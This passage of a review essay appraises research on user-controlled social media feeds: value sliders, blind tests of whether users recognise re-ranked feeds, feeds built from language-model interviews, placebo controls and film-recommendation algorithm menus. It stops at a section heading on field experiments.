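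Seven annotators judged how well 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen Bonsai feeds matched other people's written requests. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% as not relevant, and said that 7% were posts the user had asked not to see. These figures measure how well Bonsai followed instructions, not how much the feeds' owners enjoyed the posts.

Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*, a Princeton University news article, reports that most participants enjoyed being able to curate their feeds but found it took considerable effort. The paper's own account is more mixed:

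- Four people worked hard on their feeds and thought the improvement was worth it.
- Five were satisfied with the first version, made few edits and saw no point in doing more.
- Six found that their first feed fell short, and either stopped using it or built another that worked better.

One of those six had asked for local people and for accounts followed by the people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on where users lived and could not suggest accounts based on who followed them, but it still produced a feed, which was full of strangers. The participant found it overwhelming, then had more success with a feed about print media and zines. Users who type a request into a text box may not discover that it is impossible until they have read the results.

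El Malki and colleagues conclude that participants who put in more effort generally got more rewarding feeds, but the usage records complicate this. The two people who regenerated their feeds most often, 16 and 13 times, loaded them 31 and 56 times a week, below the median of 68. The three heaviest users regenerated theirs five times or fewer and accounted for about half of all loads. Repeated regeneration may be a sign that something is wrong. A different kind of effort may make feeds more rewarding. One of the heaviest users spent an extra five minutes adding specific accounts and said that this "sharpened the feed dramatically".

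Several participants, like one PILOT user, were relieved to separate their feeds from social gestures such as following someone. One participant felt obliged to follow certain academics to be a good member of the community. Bonsai let people leave such accounts' posts out of a feed without unfollowing them.

Writing down preferences was also difficult or uncomfortable for some participants. One who wanted a feed to match their sense of humour found it "pretty hard" to describe. A humour slider lets people quickly ask for more jokes, but not for the kind they find funny. Another participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. A third felt bad about setting explicit rules for news, but admitted that their ordinary feeds were echo chambers too. In such cases, a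 written instruction may leave out what the person most wants to change.

The effort also put off people who liked the result. One participant was very happy with a feed free of politics but still wanted it to learn from their behaviour, because they wanted both more control and "to continue to be lazy". El Malki and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which users state their goals and the system learns the details from what they do. That would reduce the work for users, but the system would again have to infer what a click means.

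### Enthusiasm without a comparison

People may enjoy any tool while it is new, so a long trial is needed to see whether the enjoyment lasts. Bonsai's 11-day trial is a better test of this than Alexandria's ten-minute one. But people who volunteer to try a feed builder are probably more interested in building feeds than most users, and participants may praise a tool out of politeness when the researchers asking about it are paying them. In all three projects, members of the team that built the tool also interpreted the interviews.

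Without a comparison group, it is also hard to say what people were comparing the tool with. Nine of Bonsai's 15 participants had been using only Bluesky's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. Their approval is weak evidence that they prefer Bonsai to engagement ranking, although many of them could also compare it with what they remembered of X.

Barua and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their trial of Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension that prompts users to reconsider their preferences. People in the comparison group received no prompts but also believed they were using Compass. Both groups therefore had similar reasons to be hopeful or polite, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the prompts than from a placebo effect.

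*Evaluating Email Digests as an Interface for Intentional Social Media Consumption* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, extended Bonsai by sending its selections as a periodic newsletter with feedback buttons. Seventeen participants, five of whom did not use Bluesky, tried it over several weeks. They described reading the newsletter as more intentional than scrolling, but it did not necessarily reduce the time they spent on social media.

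## Blind tests of whether people recognise the feed they asked for

Participants in the Alexandria, PILOT and Bonsai trials knew they were looking at a feed they had made, so some of their praise may have been for the idea rather than the feed itself. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues withheld that information in two preregistered experiments. People saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side and had to pick the one that followed certain values.

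### The circle behind the sliders

Both experiments used Schwartz's 19 values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define a basic value as a goal that guides a person across many situations. They treat the values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, which researchers can cut into 19 narrow values, ten broader ones or four large groups:

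- Self-transcendence includes caring, equality and tolerance.
- Conservation includes tradition, security and obeying rules.
- Self-enhancement includes achievement, power and wealth.
- Openness to change includes independent thought and novelty.

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement on the circle of values, so caring conflicts with achievement. Trying to impress people tends to get in the way of looking after them. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported the predicted order of values around the circle.

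The circle describes people's motives, though, and a single post can combine opposing values. Someone who thanks the teacher who helped them win a prize expresses both achievement and caring, so a feed can sometimes satisfy a user who asks for more of both.

### Picking out a single value

For the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire measuring how important each value was to them. The researchers gave each participant's top value a weight of 1 and all the others 0, then re-ranked up to 270 posts from the "For You" feed. The participant saw the first 20 posts in that order beside the first 20 in X's order, read a definition of the value, and said which feed contained more content reflecting it. The researchers repeated the test three times, using new posts and the participant's next three values. They skipped any value that none of the available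 posts expressed.

Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 rounds, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If they always chose correctly when they noticed a difference and guessed when they didn't, they noticed one in about 52% of rounds.

Fifty-two people were right in all four rounds, compared with about nine expected from guessing. If everyone had the same 76.1% chance of being right in each round, the expected number would be 47, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few unusually perceptive people. Participants had a reason to look closely because four right answers earned a 50-cent bonus.

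The researchers took the values from the questionnaire, so nobody in this experiment had asked for the feeds they were judging. The 76.1% figure shows that the labels and the sorting together produce a difference people can see, at least for values that matter to them.

The rate varied a lot between values:

| Value (Schwartz's name) | People | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
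| Power (dominance) | 4 | 100% | 100–100% |
| Connection to nature (preservation of nature) | 10 | 90.0% | 60–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79.5–97.4% |
| Equality (universal concern) | 55 | 89.1% | 81.8–96.4% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73.3–96.7% |
| Independent thoughts (self-directed thoughts) | 84 | 72.6% | 63.1–81.0% |
| Personal security | 36 | 69.4% | 55.6–83.3% |
| Pleasure (hedonism) | 39 | 69.2% | 53.8–82.1% |
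| Novelty (stimulation) | 18 | 66.7% | 44.4–88.9% |
| Wealth (resources) | 8 | 62.5% | 25–100% |
| Independent actions (self-directed actions) | 71 | 62.0% | 50.7–73.2% |
| Respect (interpersonal conformity) | 17 | 47.1% | 23.5–70.6% |

Some of these figures rest on very few people, because participants judged only values they held strongly. Four people judged power and all four were right, which would happen one time in 16 by guessing. Its interval has no width only because the researchers computed it by resampling the answers, and resampling four right answers can never produce a wrong one. (The paper's text gives the 100% to nature instead, but its table has nature at 90%.)

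Even the gap between achievement and hedonism is uncertain, because people gave 26 right answers out of 30 for achievement and 27 out of 39 for hedonism, and the intervals overlap. The evidence is firmer that people recognise caring and equality more easily than independence. They gave 84 right answers out of 94 (89%) for caring and equality combined, and 105 out of 155 (68%) for independent thoughts and independent actions combined.

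### Why some values are harder to spot

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that most people know what caring looks like, whereas "independent actions" is vaguer. The second is that X's usual feed may already contain plenty of posts expressing some values. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in the engagement feeds the researchers measured, so moving more such posts to the top makes less difference. A user who wants pleasure may fail to recognise the feed they asked for because X was already supplying pleasure, in which case they lose little.

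Neither explanation quite fits respect, where only eight of 17 people were right. People often show respect by leaving something unsaid, which is hard to see in a post. But with so few people, the true rate could easily be well above half.

Disagreement about individual posts is another possible cause. Epstein and colleagues measured how far one person's ratings fell from the average of everyone else's, on a 0-to-6 scale. The distance was 1.62 for caring, among the largest of any value, and 0.41 for personal security, the smallest. Yet people were much better at recognising caring than personal security, the opposite of what we would expect if such disagreement were the main problem. Disagreements about single posts may partly cancel out over a page of 20.

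The rarity of some values might explain this pattern better. Raters agree about a value that rarely appears because most of them answer 0 every time. But the tool also has few posts with that value to move up, so the two feeds look much the same.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts without telling them how it was ranked. Participants practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. When the feed was ranked by caring or achievement, they did little better than chance. These rankings came from an older and less accurate classifier than GPT-4o, and predicting the order of two posts is a different task from comparing two pages. Still, people in the blind test probably succeeded with caring and achievement partly because they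 were told which value to look for. A user who has just moved a slider also knows this.

### Several values at once

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 participants set the weights themselves. The researchers divided them into six groups. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but five groups could move at most one, two, three, four or five of them, respectively, while the sixth could move them all. Participants watched their own posts re-order as they adjusted the sliders, then took four blind tests with new posts.

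Participants picked the right feed 63.4% of the time. Those who had changed exactly one slider scored 72.6%, and those who had changed more scored 61.5%. On the same assumption about guessing as before, the first group noticed a difference in about 45% of rounds and the second in about 23%, a larger gap than the one between their scores. Judging by the averages, only about 43 people changed a single slider.

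The statistical evidence for the drop is mixed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first looked for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no significant one (p = 0.14, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They then compared people who had changed one slider with everyone else and found a significant difference (p = 0.02). They call the second analysis exploratory because they chose it after looking at the results. Such tests are less reliable because data can usually be split in some way that looks significant.

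However, an earlier pilot with 150 people supports this split. Recognition there also fell once people changed more than one slider, and then levelled off. A straight line fits that pattern badly, so the first test could easily have missed it.

In a further check, the researchers repeated the one-slider and 19-slider conditions with 69 new people, who had to tell their own feed from a random shuffle of the same posts instead of from X's order. Recognition was 71.1% with one slider and 69.4% with all 19, so the drop almost disappeared. The 19-slider group in the main experiment had scored 61.0%. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's order may be harder to distinguish because it already reflects some of what users value. But the two 19-slider groups had only 37 and 47 people, so the eight-point gap between them could well be chance.

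People still chose correctly about 70% of the time when the alternative was a random shuffle. This helps rule out another explanation, that regular X users could have recognised X's version from experience and picked the other one without noticing any values in it. Recognising X's usual feed would not have helped them against a shuffle.

A mixture of values is therefore probably harder to recognise than a single value, but there is little reason to think that 19 sliders are worse than five. The initial drop probably occurs because the values dilute one another. If one value determines the order, all 20 posts on the page may express it, but if five values have equal weight and each post expresses one of them, each value gets about four posts, which may be hardly more than usual.

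Popowski and colleagues found something similar with writing quality. When an algorithm ranked posts by quality alone, people predicted its choices at least about 80% of the time. When it favoured good or bad writing depending on how many likes a post had, accuracy fell to around 60% at best. They argue that people can predict a ranking only if its parts fit together as one familiar idea. By that reasoning, a user who turns up caring, equality and tolerance should recognise the result more easily than one who turns up caring, wealth and novelty, though neither team tested this directly.

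### Why lowering a value is harder to see

The one-slider group scored slightly lower than participants in the first experiment, who judged feeds that always had more of a value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that people in the second experiment could also turn a value down or choose a smaller weight. A smaller weight can't explain the lower score, because any positive setting on a single slider puts the posts in the same order. Turning a value down could affect recognition.

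If the tool has 210 posts to rank and one in ten expresses tradition, X's first 20 posts would include about two that do.

| Setting for tradition | Posts expressing it, of the first 20 | Posts shared with X's first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (X's order) | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 18 |

Turning tradition up replaces almost every post on X's page, while turning it down replaces only two, so a user who turned it down would have to notice that something already rare was missing. The paper doesn't report recognition separately for values turned up and values turned down. If many people in the one-slider group turned a value down, the 72.6% may understate how well people recognise a value they have turned up.

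### How hard the sliders were to use

After setting the sliders, participants rated on a seven-point scale how hard they had worked and how mentally demanding the controls were. The researchers adapted both questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, and averaged the answers. The one-slider group reported the lowest load, at 1.42, but no difference between groups was statistically significant.

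This is weak evidence that letting people move more sliders has no downside. Comparing every pair among six groups takes 15 tests, and the researchers used a stricter threshold for each one to avoid false positives, so they could have missed a moderate difference. All six groups also saw the same 19 sliders. Someone allowed to move only one still had to look through the list to decide which, and one participant who could move five found it "tough only choosing five". The effort of choosing may have roughly offset the overload that some people with no limit reported.

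Participants gave these ratings before the blind tests, so the ratings cover the effort of setting up a feed but not of working out whether it had followed the settings.

### How the weights related to people's own values

The 47 people who could move every slider had also filled in the questionnaire about their personal values. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the slider settings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.39, and 44 of the 47 were positive. Only 18 were statistically significant, but each was based on at most 19 values, which is too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably.

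An average of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in people's weights unexplained. It may also be somewhat inflated, because participants completed the questionnaire just before they saw the sliders. For example, someone who had just said that equality mattered a great deal may have felt they should ask for more of it.

Thirteen other people, recruited through university mailing lists, thought aloud as they used the same sliders, and their comments suggest why the match is loose. Many started with a topic in mind. One wanted posts about AI and turned up achievement to get them, which also brought up a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". They would have welcomed the subject somewhere with better discussion. A platform that inferred weights from a personality questionnaire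 would give this participant the opposite of what they asked for.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether people's settings followed Schwartz's circle, with similar weights for neighbouring values and opposing weights for values on opposite sides. They report a weak correlation of −0.15 and interpret it as support for the circle. But their printed formula for distance on the circle gives neighbours the highest number and opposites the lowest, so a negative correlation would mean that people tended to raise opposite values together. A misprint in the formula seems more likely than a reversed result, but the published description isn't enough to confirm this.

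### How far the new order departed from X's

To compare the two orders, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of posts:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose X ranks a joke first, a news report second and a prize announcement third, and the user's settings swap the first two. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 when the orders are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

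Tau averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds, four for each of the 47 people. Ignoring ties, about 53% of pairs stayed in X's order and 47% were reversed. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so a few people's settings largely reproduced X's order and a few came closer to reversing it.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from the average tau that "current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values that users want to see". The average alone does not support this, because a random shuffle of the posts would have an average tau of 0 without being an improvement. Tau shows that the sliders changed the order a great deal, but the researchers did not ask whether users welcomed the change. Tau also leaves out X's earlier decision about which couple of hundred posts to send, which may reflect users' interests quite well even if the order does not.

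The feeds that people arranged for Kim and colleagues also had little overlap with an engagement ranking. Most of those participants said they were more satisfied with their own feeds, which the overlap score alone could not have shown.

### Which values rose

The researchers also measured how strongly each value appeared in a feed. They added up the model's scores for the 20 posts, giving less weight to posts further down:

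strength = sum of (value score ÷ log₂(position + 1))

The first post counts in full, the third counts half, and the twentieth counts less than a quarter. If every post expressed a value as strongly as possible, that value's strength would be about 42.

In X's order, values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 and those with a social focus 1.55. Hedonism was highest, at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. Re-ranking raised all four of Schwartz's groups:

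| Group | Average increase in strength |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 4.47 |
| Openness to change | 3.83 |
| Conservation | 1.31 |
| Self-enhancement | 1.27 |

People's settings therefore shifted their feeds mostly towards concern for others and towards independence and novelty. The shift towards independence and novelty is a little surprising, since X's order was already strong in novelty and pleasure. Users apparently did not feel that engagement ranking had forced those values on them.

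All four groups rose partly because of how the ranking works. A photo of someone's lunch scores 0 on most values, so when a user turns several values up, it moves down the feed and posts that express almost any value take its place. A post that expresses caring may also express tradition, so turning up caring can raise tradition too, even if the user never touched that slider.

The reported increases are probably overstated as well, because the same model's scores determined the order of the posts and measured the result. If GPT-4o mistakenly gives a post 6 for caring, the post moves to the top of a caring user's feed and then counts as evidence that the feed contains more caring. Human ratings of the finished feeds would have avoided this problem.

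### Recognising a feed without liking it

The researchers did not ask people in either experiment which feed they would rather read. The feeds that are easiest to recognise are often extreme. Twenty posts in a row about caring are easy to identify, but many people who value caring would be tired of them halfway through. A designer who tried to maximise recognisability would avoid the mixtures that make a feed pleasant to read.

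People can also benefit from a change they wouldn't recognise in a blind test. Someone who turns down a rare kind of hostile post might lose two posts out of 20 and feel better for it, yet be unable to say which of two pages followed their settings. But if they can't see what a slider did, they can't tell whether to move it further, move it back or leave it alone.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people preferred a feed built from interviews about what they wanted to see to a baseline feed. Of the participants, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference.

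## Experiments that compare satisfaction with different kinds of control

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues compared two custom feeds that participants had specified. The 48% who preferred the interview-based feed chose it over the other custom feed, so the experiment shows which way of giving instructions produces a feed that people like more. It can't show whether they would like either feed more than the ordinary one they get from X or Bluesky.

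### An interview against an unaided description

The researchers recruited 400 American X users through two sites for paid online tasks. Each participant thought of a few kinds of feed they might enjoy, chose one and wrote a description of the posts they wanted in it. This description produced the baseline feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of two ways to write a second description.

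One group answered questions from GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The questions covered the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, with a target of two or three questions on each. GPT-5 offered examples, and participants marked each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. GPT-5 then wrote a detailed description of which posts to put at the top, which to penalize and which to leave out. The other group wrote their second description themselves, with written advice to consider the same things.

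GPT-5 used each description to pick and rank posts from a fixed set of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

| | After an interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline feed | 29% | 28% |

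The written advice brought no significant gain, so a second try or a checklist alone does not explain the interview's advantage. Many people who got the advice changed their description so little that the two feeds shared posts, and some could not tell the feeds apart.

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the matching baseline feeds. They disliked 22% of the posts in the interview feeds and 28% in the baseline feeds. On a page of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

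### The articulation gap

Popowski, Wu and colleagues attribute the result to an "articulation gap", meaning that when people describe the custom feed they want, they fail to foresee many of the choices that will decide whether they like it. One participant asked for sports news and got a baseline feed that was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but had not said that this was northeast Ohio.

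The researchers connect this with two findings from psychology. People tend to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, and they tend to plan for the best case. For example, someone who asks for funny posts imagines good jokes and forgets to rule out cruel ones. Librarians have long dealt with a similar problem by following up a reader's first request with questions until they understand what the reader needs.

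The gap may exist partly because people have not yet formed the preference. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. If the interviewer had suggested different examples, participants might have stated different preferences and been just as pleased with the results.

A humour slider leaves the same gap, but users can adjust the slider after seeing the result. Participants in this experiment could correct the interviewer's description only before the feed appeared. The experiment therefore does not show whether a few rounds of adjustment would work as well as an interview.

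### Stricter judges and narrower feeds

People who had gone through the interview rated posts more harshly than the written-advice group did, including posts in their baseline feed. The researchers estimated that the odds of a higher rating for a baseline post were 1.36 times as great in the written-advice group as in the interview group. Everyone had written their baseline description before being randomly assigned to a group, so the baseline feeds should have been equally good on average. The researchers suggest that the interview made people more exacting by making them think harder about what they wanted.

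This roughly cancelled out the improvement. Within the interview group, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as high for posts from the new feed as for posts from the baseline. Dividing 1.28 by 1.36 gives 0.94, so interviewed people rated their improved feed about the same as other people rated a feed based on their first, unaided description. A tool can improve people's feeds without making them more satisfied if it also raises their expectations.

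A sizeable share of those who preferred the baseline complained that the interview feed lacked variety. One called it "extremely repetitive". Like Alexandria, the system scored each post separately, so it could not meet a request for a balanced mix. Detailed requests also left too few matching posts. If 160 posts are on the right subject and each of four further requirements rules out half of what remains, only ten posts meet them all, and the other ten places in the feed go to posts that don't. A Star Wars fan found more Star Wars in the baseline feed than in the interview feed, which included some posts that seemed unrelated.

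An earlier version of the interviewer was tested on 102 people. After the interview, 40% preferred the new feed and 38% the baseline, even though people approved of more of the posts in the interview feeds (67%, compared with 60% in the baseline feeds). The researchers then rewrote the interviewer's instructions so that it would aim for a suitable level of detail and suggest only kinds of posts that were likely to exist. The clearer result in the main experiment may depend on such changes.

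The baseline was also easier to beat than a platform's own feed. Neither custom feed could offer photographs, videos or posts from friends. A few participants got blank feeds because nothing in the fixed set matched.

Expectations could also have helped the interview feed. While they waited for their feeds, participants rated how successfully they had described what they wanted. The average was 17.1 out of 20 after an interview and 15.1 after written advice. The feeds were unlabelled, but participants could often have guessed which one was based on their answers, and those who thought the interview had gone well had reason to favour that feed.

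### Sliders that do nothing

Expectations can improve people's opinion of a feed even when the control doesn't work. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018), which combined interviews with an online experiment. People viewed their Twitter feed ten posts at a time, either with a slider labelled "Popularity" or with no control. One version of the slider filtered posts by popularity, while a placebo version showed a random selection whatever its setting.

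*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found that people with a slider were more satisfied with their feed whether or not the slider worked. A placebo slider, which did nothing, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

When the posts did not match the setting, users often blamed themselves. They also easily found reasons why an unexpected post fitted the setting, such as that a post with few likes might be popular among experts.

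This is a problem for any study that gives people a control and asks how they like it. If people rate their feed one point higher after using value sliders, they might have rated it just as high with sliders connected to nothing. Interviews do little to solve this, because people who can explain away a broken slider will also describe convincingly how it improved their feed. The blind tests of the Schwartz system avoid the problem, but they measured recognition, not enjoyment.

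Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the existing controls on social media sites made little difference to users' satisfaction. People relied instead on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they did not want. A control may need to produce a visible change to raise satisfaction, even as a placebo, and many of the platforms' own settings act slowly or invisibly.

### A much smaller effect in newer experiments

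Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, studied the question again with 762 people from a panel designed to represent American adults. Participants chose topics such as news, sport or cute photos, then browsed a feed of matching tweets for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly gave each participant a working popularity slider, a placebo slider, a button that swapped the first two threads in the feed, or no control. Some of those without a control saw the posts in random order, and everyone else initially saw the newest posts first.

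The groups allowed the team to test four explanations of the 2018 result:

| Possible reason for greater satisfaction | Who should be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Those who use a slider, working or not | Slight increase |
| Clicking is pleasant in itself | Those who use any control, even the swap button | No meaningful increase |
| People like having the option | Those who have a slider but leave it alone | No increase |
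| A random order is more interesting | Those with a random feed and no control | No meaningful increase |

The largest difference between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and a random feed with no control. The team estimated a 96% probability that the true difference was below 0.45 points. Among people who used the placebo slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and the effect on satisfaction was similarly small.

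The average difference is small partly because only about 30% of people used the sliders. If the others gained nothing, a difference of 0.13 across the whole group means an average of about 0.4 among those who used them. At the top of the plausible range, that average would be about 1.4, so this experiment alone does not contradict the one-point effect from 2018.

Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, are more informative on this point. Participants used the working slider in 64% of sessions, but it did not increase average satisfaction. The upper limit on any increase was 0.43 points, or about 0.7 for each person who used the slider. The team also tried the vaguer slider from 2018, which had no explanation and was always active, and had some people try several versions in turn. Neither change restored the large effect.

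Hsu and colleagues think the 2018 placebo may have been useful by accident, because it showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider was the only way to see more. In the newer experiments, people could keep scrolling.

The newer result is better evidence about popularity sliders, but it doesn't rule out a placebo effect for value sliders. The working slider barely raised satisfaction either, perhaps because few people care how popular a post is, or because 60 seconds is too short to care about anything in a feed. A slider for reducing hostility might raise users' hopes more, and so produce larger placebo and real effects. Placebo effects could be especially likely with tools advertised as using artificial intelligence. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed that an AI was adapting a game or a set of word puzzles to them felt more immersed or thought they had performed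 better, although there was no AI.

### A test with working, inert and absent sliders

To separate the benefit of better posts from the benefit of feeling in control, researchers could randomly give people working value sliders, inert ones that look identical, or none. Everyone would then rate the same thing, their satisfaction with the posts. Hypothetical results might look like this:

| Group | Average satisfaction, out of 7 |
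|---|---|
| No sliders | 4.0 |
| Inert sliders | 4.6 |
| Working sliders | 5.0 |

The two benefits follow by subtraction:

benefit of better posts = working − inert = 0.4

benefit of feeling in control = inert − none = 0.6

A study without the inert group would report a gain of 1.0 and probably credit all of it to the ranking.

A good inert slider is hard to make. If nothing moves, people will notice. If the slider shuffles the posts, it replaces the platform's order with a random one, which may be worse. If it is worse, the inert group would be less satisfied for a reason unrelated to control, and the working sliders would look better than they are. Researchers could instead apply each person's weights to values that the person had left at zero, so someone who turned up humour might get more posts about tradition. The page would change about as much as it does with working sliders, but not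 in the way the user asked. Some users would notice, so the researchers should ask at the end whether people thought the sliders worked, and then explain the deception.

Such a test would need many more people than the short trials had. If ratings typically vary by about 1.5 points from person to person, a standard calculation shows that a test needs roughly 36 people per group to reliably detect a one-point difference, and about 400 per group to detect a 0.3-point difference. Interviews with a dozen users can't distinguish a small real benefit from a small placebo effect.

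The test would be more useful with a fourth group, whose members would state their weights in a questionnaire and later receive a feed ranked by those weights, with no sliders and no mention of the questionnaire. They would get the better posts without the experience of adjusting anything. If they were as satisfied as people with working sliders, a platform could ask users once what they want instead of giving them sliders.

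### Earlier experiments with film recommendations

Researchers let people adjust recommendations well before language models could score posts for values. Much of this work took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota.

In a 2015 GroupLens experiment, reported in *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper and colleagues let users adjust how popular their recommended films should be. Users said the adjusted list suited their preferences better than the original list and was more helpful for finding something to watch. Most wanted better-known films, while a minority wanted more obscure ones. But users were comparing the adjusted list with the original, so their expectations could explain some of the improvement.

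Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015), in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, studied what people did rather than what they said. When 3,005 existing users came to a new version of MovieLens, the site randomly assigned each user one of three algorithms and pointed out a menu for changing it. The menu listed four algorithms, with names from role-playing games. The "Peasant" was not personalized, the "Warrior" and the "Wizard" used the person's ratings in different ways, and the "Bard" used groups of films that the person had picked.

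Over five months, 748 people (25%) switched algorithms at least once, and 539 of them settled on a different one from the one they started with. Switchers typically made three changes, and 44% made all of their changes in their first visit. The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed closely by the Warrior. Few chose the Peasant, but its description said that it was not personalized, so people may have rejected the idea of unpersonalized recommendations rather than the films it recommended.

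The share of people who used the menu is close to the 30% who touched the sliders in the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues. When most people ignore a control, the average benefit will look small even if the people who use it benefit a lot. A study that recruits only people who want to adjust their feeds will find a larger average benefit than a platform would if it gave the same control to everyone.

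Among users with at least a month of data, 83% of those who switched algorithms came back a week or more later, compared with 55% of those who did not. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the menu may not have caused this difference, since keen users are more likely both to explore menus and to return. Among people who never switched, their assigned algorithm made no detectable difference to whether they returned, even though one of the three was not personalized. Return visits may therefore be too crude a measure to show whether people are getting better recommendations.

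The experiment also gives a reason to distrust first impressions. In an earlier study by the same group, people who looked at a single list of ten films showed no measurable preference between the two personalized methods, and unfamiliar films put them off. In the later experiment, over months of use, more people settled on the Wizard, which recommended the least popular films of the three main algorithms. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar recommendations hurt an algorithm at first but may help it later. If feeds work the same way, a one-session test would favour familiar posts, and some people who reject a re-ranked feed in the first ten minutes might have come to like it.

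### Better posts or a sense of control

*Choosing What You Want Versus Getting What You Want* (Hsu and Karahalios, 2024) reports a small YouTube experiment that shows how to separate making a choice from getting what one wants. In the experiment, 45 people watched a video with one advertisement. Some saw the advertisement before the video, some saw it halfway through, and 15 chose between the two. Thirteen of the 15 chose to see it before the video.

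People who got the advertisement halfway through were less satisfied. But those who chose the timing were about as satisfied as those who got the advertisement first without choosing, so the timing itself affected satisfaction much more than the choice did. The experiment had so few people that it could have missed a modest benefit from choosing, and feeling in control of an advertisement may matter less to people than feeling in control of a whole feed.

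Two studies that Hsu and Karahalios cite had similar results. In one, people rated a news page that researchers had tailored to their browsing history about as highly as a page they had customized themselves, provided they had reassurances about privacy. In the other, choosing an advertisement improved people's attitude to it only when they had little interest in the product.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on a more basic question, whether choosing makes people feel more likely to get a good outcome. Earlier research had suggested that people feel luckier when they pick their own lottery ticket, even if every ticket has the same chance of winning. In the new experiments, choosing rarely had this effect unless it really improved people's chances. The experiments measured expectations, not enjoyment, but they are some evidence against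 the idea that any choice, even one that changes nothing, makes people feel powerful.

People also don't always like a design more when it gives them a stronger sense of control. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested changes to the way people scroll through TikTok. Participants most liked the design that divided the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler than those of the alternatives.

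Together, these experiments suggest that better posts increase satisfaction more than the feeling of control does. The interview experiment by Popowski, Wu and colleagues gives the most relevant estimate of the effect of better posts, because participants had specified both of the feeds they compared. The gain was about one more liked post in 20, and expectations may account for some of it. Estimates of the effect of feeling in control range from one point out of seven in 2018 to almost nothing in the larger and more careful experiments of 2025.

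Neither estimate comes from a study of value sliders, so it is almost entirely unknown how much of people's satisfaction with sliders would come from better posts and how much from a feeling of control. For a designer who wants satisfied users, the safer assumption is that the posts matter more, because a slider that only makes people feel in control will probably disappoint them once they notice that their feed hasn't improved.

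## Long field experiments with re-ranked feeds

Researchers have to change people's real feeds and wait to find out whether a different ranking leaves people better off. Three large experiments have done this, lasting from a week to several months. In all three, the researchers chose the rankings and assigned them at random, so the results show what re-ranking does over time but not what people gain by choosing the weights themselves.

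Stray and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, named after the competition that supplied three of its five rankings. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down. *Science* published a later version in 2025. Brady, Doyle and colleagues built whole feeds for Bluesky users and published the results in *Nature* as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

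| Experiment | People | Length | Sites | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Six months | Facebook, X, Reddit | Each platform's own ranking |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Ten days, seven of them with re-ranking | X | X's own ranking |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 | Eight weeks | Bluesky | An engagement feed and a chronological feed |

All three experiments took place during or just after the 2024 US presidential campaign. Political posts were unusually common then, so re-ranking them may have had a larger effect than it would in a year with fewer of them.

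### The rankings that researchers chose

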